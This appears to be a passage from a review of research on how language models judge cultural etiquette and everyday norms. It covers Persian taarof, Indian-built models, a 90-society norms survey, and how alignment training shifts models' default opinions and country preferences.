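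The model plays one of the characters and replies in its own words. GPT-4 then decides whether the reply meets a written expectation, such as declining an offer at first. GPT-4's decisions matched human judgments on 94% of 50 sampled replies.

In one scenario, the model plays a taxi passenger in Iran whose driver says at the end of the ride, "Be my guest this time." The driver is being courteous and still expects his fare, so the passenger should insist on paying. A model that takes the offer literally, thanks him and leaves without paying is polite by general standards but has misread the offer.

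A model that refused every offer would also make mistakes. When a boss gets up to pour himself coffee and offers an employee some, the employee should decline at first. When an employee brings a special tea from her own culture to a meeting and offers it to the CEO, the CEO should accept, because refusing could seem disrespectful. Both are offers of a drink at work, so the model has to tell from the circumstances which one calls for a ritual refusal.

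The researchers gave 30 of the scenarios to 33 people: 11 native Persian speakers, 11 heritage speakers (who have a family connection to the language), and 11 non-Iranians.

| Accuracy (%) | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 81.8 | 90.9 |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0 | 87.3 |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3 | 81.8 |
| Five models | 34–42 | 76–93 |

The models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and its Persian-tuned relative Dorna) did about as well as foreigners. Gohari Sadr and colleagues call this a bias toward Western-style directness. They may be right, but anyone who took offers at face value would show the same pattern, whatever culture they had learned it from. The models did best on gifts, which were the hardest topic in NormAd. In taarof, the main rule for gifts is to decline them first, which doesn't require knowing arbitrary details such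 as the right number of flowers. The researchers also point out that Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette have similar customs.

An answer's general politeness was a poor guide to whether it met the Persian expectation. A classifier called Polite Guard rated 84.5% of Llama 3's answers polite or somewhat polite, but 41.7% of the answers met the Persian expectation. In one scenario, a male coworker offers some of his lunch, and Llama 3 replies that it would love to try some and asks what he has. The reply is friendly but doesn't meet the Persian expectation. An annotator who rewarded courteous answers during preference tuning would reward it.

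GPT-4o sometimes gave the right answer for the wrong reason. When a female coworker offered lunch, it declined, as taarof requires, but explained that sharing food would be inappropriate given their genders. The expected response is the same for men and women. Across 110 matched pairs of scenarios, GPT-4o met the expectation 43.6% of the time with women and 30.9% with men, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed a similar gap. GPT-4o's accuracy therefore probably overstates how well it understood the custom. Several non-Iranian participants also reasoned from gender, for instance that a gentleman doesn't let a woman pay.

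### Persian prompts and Persian training

Removing the words "in Iran" from the English prompts made almost no difference to the scores of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku or DeepSeek V3, but translating the prompts into Persian made a large difference. DeepSeek V3 went from 36.6% to 68.6% on the scenarios that call for taarof, and GPT-4o gained 33 points. The models evidently contained the knowledge to do much better, but English prompts that merely named the country didn't elicit it.

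This is a problem for English-only tests like NormAd, although taarof may be a special case because so much of it consists of set phrases. A model that has learned to write Persian will have learned many of them. No comparable phrase would cue a model to the rule against passing the salt with the left hand.

Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on Persian text did not improve its score on the scenarios that call for taarof. Dorna, the fine-tuned model, scored 40.7%, against 41.7% for Llama 3. Persian prompts raised Dorna's score by 11 points and Llama 3's by 13, so Dorna had no advantage in Persian either.

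Training on the custom itself worked far better. Gohari Sadr and colleagues built 532 training examples, including appropriate and inappropriate replies to the same scenarios, and held back 105 scenarios for testing. Of these, 78 called for taarof, and Llama 3 originally got 29 right. It got 46 right after supervised fine-tuning and 62 (79.5%) after preference tuning with DPO, which was close to the native speakers' score. DPO also raised its score from 17 to 19 on the 27 scenarios where taarof was out of place, so it hadn't simply learned to refuse everything. Without any training, putting 12 worked examples in the prompt raised its accuracy where taarof was expected from 37% to 58%.

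DPO may have partly taught the model a formula. In one test, a friend offers to pay for popcorn at a cinema, and the tuned model insists on paying because the friend is "a guest in our home". The researchers list this as a success, and the model did offer to pay, but its reason doesn't fit the setting. The training and test scenarios also draw on the same kinds of taarof, so the experiment shows that a few hundred examples can teach a model this custom, but not that they would improve its etiquette more widely.

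### Models built for India

In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2026) tested whether models trained for Indian languages and users judge Indian norms better than global models do. They compared six Indian models, including Sarvam-M, Nanda and Krutrim-2, with six global ones, including GPT-4o, Mistral 3.1 and Llama 3.1. All twelve were instruct models. The test used 71 NormAd stories, 29 Indian and 42 American, though the paper's methods section lists 49 American stories. Each model judged every story 30 times in each of NormAd's three contexts (country, value plus country, and the written rule), with the answer options in every possible order.

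On the Indian stories, the Indian-built models averaged 38.6% when the prompt included only the country and 43.5% when it also included the value, compared with 33% for random guessing. They did better on the American stories, averaging 49.1% and 53.4%. The global models improved as the context became more explicit, but two of the Indian-built models, Airavata and Gajendra, stayed close to chance for both countries even when the prompt included the rule.

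With only 29 stories, a 95% confidence interval for a single model that scores 38.6% would extend about 18 points in each direction if each story counted once. Repeating a story 30 times shows how steady the model's answer is, but it doesn't test any more Indian customs. Agarwal and colleagues report that the gap between the countries was statistically significant for most models. But with one observation per story, a gap would have to be more than 20 points to pass even an ordinary significance test, so they probably counted the repeated runs as separate observations.

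Scores also depend on the mix of stories. Singh and colleagues showed that a model given only the country has no fair way to identify NormAd's neutral stories. If these made up a larger share of the Indian set than of the American one, the Indian scores would be lower regardless of what the models had learned about India. All 12 models did better on the American stories even when given the rule, so a lack of information about Indian customs can't explain the whole gap.

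The Cultural Atlas warns that ideas of respectful behaviour differ among India's regions, linguistic groups and religions. A model tuned on Hindi text could learn the manners of many Hindi speakers and still give answers that don't match NormAd's answer key for India.

### Missing knowledge or weak instruction-following?

Several of the Indian models build on global ones, so Agarwal and colleagues could compare them with their parent models. They also tested both on CulturalBench, a multiple-choice quiz about cultural facts, with 46 questions on India and 20 on the United States.

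| Parent → Indian-built model | NormAd, India | NormAd, US | Quiz, India | Quiz, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3.1 → Sarvam-M | 61% → 35% | up 4 points | 81% → 79% | 92% → 87% |
| Llama 2 → Airavata | up 1 point | down 4–6 points | 57% → 52% | 69% → 70% |
| Llama 2 → Gajendra | up 1 point | down 4–6 points | 57% → 45% | 69% → 59% |
| Gemma → Aryabhatta | lower | lower | 50% → 53% | 82% → 74% |

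The NormAd columns are for prompts that name only the country. Neither test gives much evidence that the extra training taught the models Indian norms. Agarwal and colleagues found a likely reason in the models' technical reports. The developers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra had relied heavily on English instruction data that they machine-translated, and an answer translated into Hindi can still give American advice about, for example, how to behave at a dinner party.

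Weak instruction-following probably explains much of the failure of Airavata and Gajendra. If a model can't apply a rule it has just read, its answers can't show whether it has learned an unwritten one. The researchers counted invalid answers as wrong and abandoned all-Hindi prompts because most of the models followed Hindi instructions poorly.

The comparison with parent models has the same weakness. The developers often started from a base model, but Agarwal and colleagues compared the result with the parent's instruct version, which had gone through the original company's alignment training. A drop could therefore mean that Hindi training damaged the model, or that the Indian developers' instruction tuning was less effective than Meta's or Google's. Agarwal and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that instruction tuning teaches a model to follow tasks without adding facts. This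 defence is fair for the quiz but weak for NormAd, where it is also unclear how well the models can follow the task.

Sarvam-M's results are harder to explain. Its score on the Indian stories fell by 26 points, or seven to eight stories out of 29, while its score on the American ones rose slightly. If the model had become worse at following instructions in general, both scores should have fallen. It also doesn't seem to have lost much knowledge of India, since its quiz score fell by only two points.

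Sarvam-M may have become more likely to call behavior acceptable. In the story about the guest who passes the salt with her left hand, it consistently classified her behavior as acceptable, while Mistral 3.1 correctly classified it as unacceptable. Such a bias would lower Sarvam-M's score on stories where someone breaks an Indian norm and could raise it on stories where an American behaves properly. Calculating Youden's J for both models would test this, because a bias toward answering yes can't inflate that measure.

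English prompts put the models in the taarof test at a disadvantage, but the quiz results don't support the same explanation for the Indian-built models. Translating the quiz questions into Hindi, with the instructions left in English, lowered accuracy for both countries and only slightly narrowed the gap between them.

Agarwal and colleagues also tested what Sarvam-M suggests when it hasn't been told that the user is Indian. They had 115 Indian participants write short texts, such as essays about a favourite food or festival, some of them with autocomplete suggestions from Sarvam-M or GPT-4o. This measures which things a model brings up, not how it judges behaviour. For foods and public figures, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian; the foods included pizza and sushi. When one participant chose India's Independence Day as a favourite festival, Sarvam-M suggested a barbecue.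 Once the researchers told the model that the user was Indian, all its first suggestions were Indian, but it still described the food with phrases such as "spices that tell a story".

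## Predicting how people in 90 societies rate everyday behaviour

Eriksson and colleagues surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies between July 2023 and May 2024 for the Global Study of Everyday Norms. People in every society rated the same list of behaviours, so the ratings show how far apart two societies are on each one. Etiquette guides rarely show this because they describe different customs for different countries.

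### The survey

The researchers paired 15 behaviours, such as talking, eating, arguing, flirting and reading a newspaper, with 10 situations, including a funeral, a job interview, a bus and a party. This gave 150 scenarios. Each participant rated a random subset of them on a six-point scale, which the researchers coded from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate). A society's mean for one scenario is typically based on about 54 ratings. To comply with local ethics reviews, the researchers left out kissing in Saudi Arabia, and both kissing and flirting in Kuwait.

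These ratings avoid several weaknesses of NormAd's answer key. They fall on a scale, and when people in a society disagree, the mean moves toward the middle. Participants also answered in a local language, using one of 41 translated questionnaires.

The survey doesn't cover gifts or visits, so it can't be used to test whether models know the customs in NormAd. Its samples also aren't nationally representative. On average, students made up 70% of a society's sample, and the mean age was 28. The researchers compared their results with those of representative surveys on questions that both included. Across 74 societies, belief in God correlated at 0.85 with the representative figures, and an index of attitudes to divorce, abortion and homosexuality correlated at 0.73 across 73 societies. This suggests that the samples differ from one another in roughly the way their populations do, at least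 on values, but there is no representative data for checking the ratings of behaviours such as singing on a bus.

### Two ways to get a difference wrong

In September 2026, Eriksson and colleagues compared the survey with estimates from GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked each model to imagine people from a named society rating a scenario on the survey's scale, and to reply with only the average rating. They ran this prompt five times for every combination of society and scenario and averaged the answers. After exploring GPT-5's results, they preregistered two predictions and tested them on the other three models.

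For a single scenario, let h be the survey mean in a society and m the model's estimate, with h̄ and m̄ as their averages across societies. In symbols, compression and cross-cultural accuracy are

compression = SD(m) / SD(h)

cross-cultural accuracy = Σ(m − m̄)(h − h̄) / √[Σ(m − m̄)² × Σ(h − h̄)²]

The sums run over the societies. The second formula is the ordinary correlation, r. The researchers calculated both measures for each scenario and averaged them over all 150.

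The following invented ratings of flirting on a bus show why both are necessary.

| | Society P | Society Q | Society R | Society S | Compression | Accuracy (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −1.2 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 | – | – |
| Model X | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Model Y | −0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Both models underestimate the differences between the four societies by half. Model X ranks the societies in the right order, so a developer could correct its estimates by doubling each society's distance from the average and then adding 0.2 to every estimate. The same correction would make Model Y's estimates worse, because Model Y places society S, the most permissive of the four, below average, and doubling the distances would move S further down.

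Multiplying the two measures gives the average change in a model's estimate for each point of real difference between societies. This is 0.5 for Model X and 0.1 for Model Y.

### Results for the four models

| Model | Compression | Accuracy (r) | Accuracy corrected for noise | Average error | Level offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.87 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.93 | −0.64 |
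| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.68 | −0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.85 | −0.44 |

All four models resemble Model Y more than Model X. Their estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the survey means did, and the models were poor at identifying which societies were more permissive. Some of the survey's variation is due to chance, because each mean comes from a limited number of people, but correcting for this raised compression only to between 0.47 and 0.54. All four models were also stricter than the participants (hence the negative offsets), and GPT-5.4 was the strictest.

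The models exaggerated the difference between good and bad behaviour but understated the difference between countries. Within a society, their ratings varied 33–58% more from scenario to scenario than people's did, so they weren't simply avoiding the ends of the scale.

A careful guesser would also produce some compression. Someone who has only a vague idea of how Mongolians differ from other people should guess close to the world average, because a bold guess in the wrong direction produces a larger error than a timid one. When estimates correlate with the truth at r, the squared error is smallest if their spread is r times the true spread. For these models that would mean a compression of about 0.23 to 0.33 on average, and they were all above it. Stretching the estimates until they varied as much as the survey would therefore probably make them less accurate. The low correlation is the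 more serious fault, because the models would need better information about individual societies to fix it.

### Kissing and talking

Accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. Averaged over the ten situations, GPT-5's estimates correlated with the survey as follows.

| Behaviour | GPT-5's accuracy (r) |
|---|---|
| Kissing on the mouth | 0.62 |
| Flirting | 0.58 |
| Cursing | 0.42 |
| Listening to music on headphones | 0.31 |
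| Arguing | 0.16 |
| Bargaining | 0.12 |
| Using a mobile phone | 0.12 |
| Reading a newspaper | 0.11 |
| Talking | 0.07 |

The other models ranked the behaviours in much the same order. GPT-5 estimated reasonably well where people accept kissing in public, but its estimates for talking were almost unrelated to which societies were more permissive. For the behaviours at the bottom of the table, the estimates therefore misrepresent the differences between societies as well as compressing them.

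A correlation can be low because societies hardly differ on a behaviour, which leaves little for a model to predict, so Eriksson and colleagues controlled for the amount of variation in the survey. All four models were still more accurate on behaviours that people considered more vulgar, with a correlation of about 0.5 between vulgarity and accuracy. Inconsiderateness had almost no relationship with accuracy. The survey had asked some participants what someone who disapproved of a behaviour would see as the main problem, with vulgar, inconsiderate and lacking sense among the options. Of the answers that named one of these three problems, 55% chose vulgarity for kissing but only 13% for talking.

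Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences in vulgarity, so the training text contains more about them. For example, travel writers warn visitors about kissing in the street but would rarely mention reading a newspaper at work. The evidence covers only 15 behaviours, although the pattern in GPT-5's results held when any one of them was removed.

The survey points to another possible reason. Eriksson and colleagues found that societies that put care and liberty above loyalty, authority and purity are more permissive overall, especially about vulgar behaviour, but relatively strict about behaviour that inconveniences other people in a particular situation. A model that ranked countries on one scale from traditional to liberal would predict ratings of kissing well and ratings of a loud phone call in a library badly. Researchers could test this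 by checking whether a model ranks societies in nearly the same order for every behaviour.

### Differences between societies

After Eriksson and colleagues removed each society's level offset, all four models had smaller errors in societies with a higher Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, education and life expectancy. GPT-5's average error ranged from 0.60 points in the best-fitting society to 1.34 in the worst.

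Much of this advantage for rich countries may come from the ratings themselves rather than from better knowledge of those countries. People in more developed societies rated acceptable behaviour higher and unacceptable behaviour lower than people elsewhere did. The models' ratings were also spread widely, so they would fit those societies better even without any specific knowledge of them. When the researchers controlled for how much a society's ratings varied and how unusual its norms were, most or all of the advantage disappeared. However, variation in ratings and development are so closely correlated that the analysis can't fully separate their effects.

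Careless answers could contribute to the same pattern. If 30% of a society's participants tick boxes at random, the society's mean ratings move 30% of the way toward zero, and a model that has the norms exactly right will appear to exaggerate them. Only 15,599 of the 25,422 participants passed the survey's attention check, and the pass rate varied greatly between societies. Eriksson and colleagues do not report how the models compare with only the participants who passed.

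Most of the West's apparent advantage disappears when the researchers measure how far each society's ratings differ from the world average on each scenario, and how much of that difference the model reproduces.

| Region | Correlation with a society's ratings | Share of its departures reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| West (38 societies) | 0.86–0.91 | 18–29% |
| Latin America (14) | 0.86–0.90 | 17–28% |
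| Asia (22) | 0.81–0.86 | 26–44% |
| Africa (16) | 0.76–0.79 | 18–33% |

The ranges cover the four models. The models' overall ratings fitted African societies worst, but they reproduced about as much of what was distinctive about African norms as about Western ones. They reproduced the most for Asian societies. Whether models know Western etiquette better therefore depends on which of the two columns one uses. "West" is also a very wide category here, since it includes all of Europe and Israel.

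Algeria and Saudi Arabia are the clearest case of two named societies that the models failed to tell apart correctly. People in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire, so translation can't explain any difference in their answers. The differences the models estimated had almost no relationship to those in the survey. For each point of difference in the survey, the estimated difference changed by between −0.02 and 0.10 points. Perhaps the models apply one set of expectations to Arab countries in general.

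### Whose norms a model uses by default

Eriksson and colleagues also had the models rate all 150 scenarios with no society named in the prompt, then compared these default ratings with each model's ratings for the 90 named societies. The default ratings of GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were closest to their ratings for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's were closest to its ratings for Australia, with the United States a very close second. Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom also ranked near the top.

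The models' ratings for the United States are not especially typical of their ratings for all 90 societies, so typicality doesn't explain why the default resembles them. When the researchers ranked each model's 90 sets of ratings by their distance from the average of the others, the United States came between 40th and 81st. The default was also closer to the American ratings (0.11–0.20 points away) than to the average over all the named societies (0.19–0.30 points away).

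But the defaults were less close to Americans' own survey ratings. In a ranking of the 90 societies by how closely their ratings matched a model's default, the United States came between 4th and 24th, depending on the model. The default is American in that naming the United States changes the answers very little, but it isn't an especially accurate account of American norms.

This is direct evidence about defaults for everyday norms. The prompts were in English, though, and that alone may suggest an English-speaking country.

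### Asking in the local language

Persian prompts had made models much better at taarof, so testing in English might also underestimate how well models can predict ratings in the 90 societies. Eriksson and colleagues tested this with 30 scenarios in 16 societies for which they had translations from the survey, including Brazil, Iran, Japan and Rwanda.

| Model | Compression, English → local | Accuracy (r), English → local |
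|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.46 → 0.58 | 0.24 → 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 → 0.72 | 0.15 → 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.41 → 0.82 | 0.24 → 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.30 → 0.43 |

Claude Opus 4.6 went from seriously understating the differences between countries to nearly matching their real size, but its accuracy hardly changed. A model may use the rating scale a little differently in each language. If it gives higher numbers in Turkish than in German, asking about each country in its own language will produce different ratings for Turkey and Germany even if people in the two countries agree.

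To check, the researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages. Claude Opus 4.6's compression for the four countries was 0.41 in English, 0.74 when all the prompts were in Turkish, and 0.80 when each prompt was in the country's own language. But for each point of real difference between countries, its estimates moved by 0.41 points in the countries' own languages, 0.40 in English and 0.24 in Turkish. Changing the language made the countries look more different without making the differences more accurate. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro improved slightly on this second measure in the countries' own languages, but the gains were no larger than their standard errors. GPT-5 did slightly worse.

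Arabic prompts didn't help the models distinguish Algeria from Saudi Arabia either. Taarof, with its many set phrases, may have been a special case.

### Another scale, another question and students

Models might handle the unusual scale from −2.5 to 2.5 badly, so the researchers replaced it with a scale from 0 to 100. Compression changed by no more than 0.03 in any model. They also asked models directly how appropriate the behaviour was in the named society, without mentioning survey participants. This raised compression to between 0.46 and 0.55 on the 30 scenarios tested, which still left the differences at about half their real size.

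A more serious worry was that most respondents were students. GPT-5 might have correctly estimated what Brazilians in general think, for example, while the survey had mostly asked Brazilian students. Eriksson and colleagues therefore changed "people" to "university students" in the prompt and compared GPT-5's new estimates with the students' own ratings in 54 societies. Accuracy was 0.30, compared with 0.28 for the original prompt. The new wording changed GPT-5's estimates considerably but brought them hardly any closer to the students' ratings.

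The researchers add that the means for students and for the full samples were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.98. Because students make up most of the full samples, this is little evidence of how non-students, such as retired farmers, would have answered. In the original survey, though, students and non-students scored about the same on the measure of moral priorities, so the student share is unlikely to account for most of the models' errors. A sample recruited at a single university could still be unusual in other ways.

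### Better than individual Americans

These results seem to contradict a finding from the previous year. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) had 555 participants from the United States rate 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview, from 0 to 9. Each participant rated 50 scenarios, which gave about 40 ratings per scenario. The researchers then asked four models to estimate the American averages.

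GPT-4.5's estimates were off by 0.68 points on average and explained 89% of the variation between scenarios. It came closer to the group's averages than any of the 555 participants did. People could answer only in whole numbers, which put them at a disadvantage, but GPT-4.5 still beat 553 of them when its estimates were rounded. With the same rounding, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7% of the participants, GPT-5 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 96.0%.

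The participants, however, gave their own judgments rather than predictions of the average, so someone who sees nothing wrong with eating on a bus would count as inaccurate even if they knew that most people disapprove. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differ, but argue that judging whether something is appropriate already involves estimating a shared standard. In a later study, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, 320 people were asked to estimate the American averages, which removed the problem. Six models still clearly outperformed the average person. People often gave extreme answers even when asked for an average.

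That study also found that different models made similar mistakes, while people's mistakes varied more from person to person and largely cancelled out in the average. Combining models therefore helped little, but combining them with people helped a great deal. As an example of a shared mistake, GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all underestimated how appropriate it is to read in church in the 2025 study. Strimling and colleagues think the models interpreted this as being absorbed in a book, while Americans thought of hymns and scripture.

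Models had a much smaller advantage over individuals across the 90 societies. On average, GPT-5 beat 55% of a society's participants, GPT-5.4 46%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 58% and Claude Opus 4.6 82%. GPT-5's figure ranged from 5% to 94% depending on the society. The models' general strictness probably explains part of these results, since the comparison didn't correct for it and the strictest model, GPT-5.4, came last, while the least strict, Claude Opus 4.6, came first.

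### How a model can do well in each society and miss the differences

Both findings can be true because these ratings depend far more on the situation than on the country. People nearly everywhere find it more appropriate to laugh at a party than at a funeral. Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025) describes the similarities between societies as much greater than the differences.

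Consider a model that ignores the country in the prompt and always gives the world average for a scenario. Suppose that ratings vary twice as much between scenarios as they do between societies on the same scenario, and that a society's departures from the average are unrelated to the average itself. The model's correlation with the ratings in each society would then be

2 / √(2² + 1²) ≈ 0.89

The model would score 0.89 everywhere without knowing anything about any particular country. Its compression would be zero because it gives each behaviour the same rating in every society. The four real models had average within-society correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. A high score of this kind is therefore not evidence that a model has adapted to a country. A study that covers only the United States can't reveal this problem.

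The models were similarly weak at estimating changes over time. Eriksson and colleagues asked them to estimate ratings from twenty years earlier for 26 societies from a previous survey. Without the scenarios about headphones, which most people would guess have become more acceptable, only Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimates of change correlated reliably with the measured change.

These results don't identify the cause of the compression. The models may have little information about most societies, or these prompts may fail to bring it out. The models may also be bad at turning what they know into numbers. Hidden reasoning before the answer doesn't seem to affect the compression much. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned before nearly every answer and the other two models ran without reasoning, yet all four had similar compression.

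All the models in these studies had gone through alignment training, and their developers have not released the base models. The compression could have begun in pretraining, if the text contained little about manners in most countries, or fine-tuning could have narrowed a wider range of answers. The American default could also have come from either stage.

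## The same models before and after alignment training: opinions and assumed countries

The developers of several smaller open models have published the base model and one or two later versions, so researchers can ask each version the same questions and see where the answers change. Ryan and colleagues (2024) used opinion surveys. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) used open questions about culture and counted the countries that the models talked about. Both studies show how a default can change during training, though neither tests judgments of etiquette.

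### Survey answers from seven countries

Ryan and colleagues studied nine models from 2023, each with about seven billion parameters: the base models Llama 2 and Mistral, four chat models built on them, and the three SFT versions that developers had released. The survey questions came from GlobalOpinionQA. Pollsters had asked most of them in only a few countries, so the researchers chose seven countries from different regions (the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia) and kept the 245 questions that people in all seven had answered.

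All nine models received the same prompt, which gives the question and the lettered options, then starts the assistant's reply with "If I had to select one of the options, my answer would be" and an opening bracket. The researchers measured the probability each model gave to each letter as the next word. The prompt names no country, so this measures a default opinion, not a default norm.

A model's probabilities and a country's survey percentages are both distributions over the same options. To compare two distributions p and q, the researchers used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each of them is from their average m:

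m = (p + q) / 2

JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ)

agreement = 1 − JSD

The sums run over the answer options. Agreement is 1 when the two distributions are identical and 0 when they have no option in common. One survey question is whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable.

| | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Not a moral issue | Depends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 33% | 16% | 47% | 4% |
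| Australia | 36% | 10% | 46% | 7% |
| Germany | 41% | 14% | 40% | 4% |
| Jordan | 3% | 86% | 11% | 2% |

A model that reproduced the American percentages exactly would have an agreement of 1 with the United States and 0.62 with Jordan, an American advantage of 38 points. Ryan and colleagues calculated the American advantage over each of the other six countries and averaged it over the questions. The table shows these averages for Llama 2 before and after alignment training, in percentage points.

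| Agreement with the US minus agreement with | Llama 2 | Llama 2 Chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 | +4.2 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 | +1.7 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 | +6.0 |

The United States' advantage over Germany and Australia did not change significantly. The other chat models followed similar trends, and all of them went from agreeing more with Nigerians to agreeing more with Americans. The models therefore shifted toward a group of countries with similar opinions, not toward the United States in particular. On the alcohol question, a model could hardly move toward Americans without also moving toward Australians and Germans.

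These figures also don't show that the chat models agreed more with Americans than the base models had. Suppose a base model doesn't understand the alcohol question and gives each of the four options a probability of 25%. Its agreement is 0.90 with the United States and 0.70 with Jordan, because Americans' answers are more evenly spread than Jordanians'. Suppose that after training it always answers "not a moral issue". Its agreement falls to 0.66 with the United States and 0.26 with Jordan. The gap in favor of the United States grows from 0.20 to about 0.40, even though the model now matches both populations less well. A change in how confidently a model answers can therefore look like a change in which population it agrees with more. The two changes are hard to separate here because alignment training also teaches models to answer multiple-choice questions.

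### Chinese models and English dialects

Ryan and colleagues repeated the survey test on two models from Chinese companies, Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B and 01.AI's Yi-6B. Relative to American opinion, the chat versions were again about as far from Jordanian, Chinese and Nigerian opinion as the base models were, or further away. If American annotators had caused the shift, it might have been absent or reversed in these models. The shift was clearest in Yi. Its developers had used only SFT, with instruction data that included a large Chinese collection, so preference tuning can't have caused it.

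The effects of each training stage on Llama 2 Chat can't be separated without its SFT version, but a second test in the same study suggests that SFT alone can open a gap between dialects. The models read transcripts of a word-guessing game between two Americans, two Indians or two Nigerians speaking English, and had to name the secret word. Mistral's base model got about 8% right in each dialect. In the SFT version that later became Zephyr, accuracy was 29 points higher for the American transcripts, 20 for the Nigerian ones and 15 for the Indian ones. Preference tuning changed the scores far less.

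### A reward model's favourite countries

The researchers also directly examined one possible source of American preferences, the reward model behind the chat model Starling. They collected 554 questions about countries from the Reddit forum AskReddit, such as which country has the best flag or which one people never want to visit again. For each question, they wrote an answer with a blank for the country, filled the blank with each of 181 countries, and scored the results with the reward model. They then ranked the countries by score, reversed the ranks for questions that ask for something bad, and averaged each country's ranks across the questions.

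The reward model's ranking of countries was very close to public opinion in the United States, as measured by the polling company Gallup. For the countries Gallup had asked Americans to rate, the rank correlation was 0.93 with the 2017 poll and 0.85 with the 2023 poll. The United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and France were near the top of both lists, and North Korea was last.

The full ranking looks less American. Morocco came first and the United States second, Botswana and Senegal were in the top ten, and Germany was in the lower half, just behind Jordan. Gallup asked about roughly 20 countries, including several that Americans feel strongly about, such as Russia, Iraq and North Korea. A reward model could get these roughly right from widely shared attitudes, so the correlation doesn't show that it had learned specifically American tastes across all countries.

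Starling's developers used this reward model to train Starling by PPO, so the reward model's preferences could have passed into Starling. To check, Ryan and colleagues ranked the countries again for each language model, this time by the probability the model assigned to the same answers. Starling's ranking correlated poorly with the reward model's but was close to those of the other models built on Mistral. The models built on Llama 2 also had similar rankings to one another, whatever alignment training they had received.

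A simple explanation is that, in PPO, the reward model scores only answers to prompts in the training set. If no prompt asks which country has the best flag, the reward model never rewards the answer "Canada", so its opinion of Canada can't directly affect the language model. Ryan and colleagues conclude that a model keeps its base model's preferences on questions outside the preference-tuning data.

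The evidence for this is a little weaker than the contrast suggests. The probability a model assigns to a sentence depends heavily on how common the words are, and "France" is a much more common word than "Turkmenistan". Models built on the same base model share these word frequencies, which could make their rankings look alike and hide a small shift in preference. Reversing the ranks for the negative questions would cancel only part of this effect, because 323 of the 554 questions are positive.

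It is also unclear whether the reward model learned its ranking from the preference data. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten reward models built on either Llama or Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, Llama-based reward models gave higher scores to words like "freedom" and "success", and Gemma-based ones to words like "love" and "friends". The difference was already present in the pretrained models, and it appeared even when developers used identical preference data. A reward model's higher scores for Canada could therefore also come from pretraining.

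### What carries over to other questions

Few alignment training prompts are likely to be about gifts or table manners, so whether the training affects models' judgments of etiquette depends partly on how far its effects spread. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this spread in a controlled experiment in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They trained three base models on American survey questions to which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. They varied the share of examples with each group's answer from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. Then they tested the models on reworded versions of the training questions and on questions left out of training.

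On the questions covered in training, models gave the majority answer even more often than their training examples did. For instance, a model whose examples gave the Democrats' answer 70% of the time sided with Democrats more than 70% of the time. On other questions, the models' answers moved in the same direction but by less, and they barely moved further once one group supplied more than about 70% of the examples. So preferences can spread to questions that training didn't cover, contrary to a strict reading of the Starling result. However, these models were trained only on opinion questions, which make up a far smaller share of a general-purpose assistant's training.

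In the taarof experiment, by contrast, Llama 3 trained on examples that covered the custom, and it improved greatly. Starling's training probably contained very little about which flag is best, and ordinary preference data may contain almost as little about whether to open a present in front of the giver.

The content of the preference pairs matters as well as their topic. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models and tracked the models' positions on 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion. SFT changed these positions quickly, in directions that depended on the data. Training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, made a small Llama 3 model much more neutral on immigration, whereas training on the Alpaca examples made it more favourable.

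Preference tuning on UltraFeedback, the dataset that the developers of Tülu and Zephyr used, generally changed these positions less. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in such datasets usually take nearly the same position, so comparing them teaches the model little about which position to take. When they built pairs whose answers took different positions, preference tuning could change the model's position considerably. But even with UltraFeedback, PPO raised the probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 20 points, while DPO raised it by one point.

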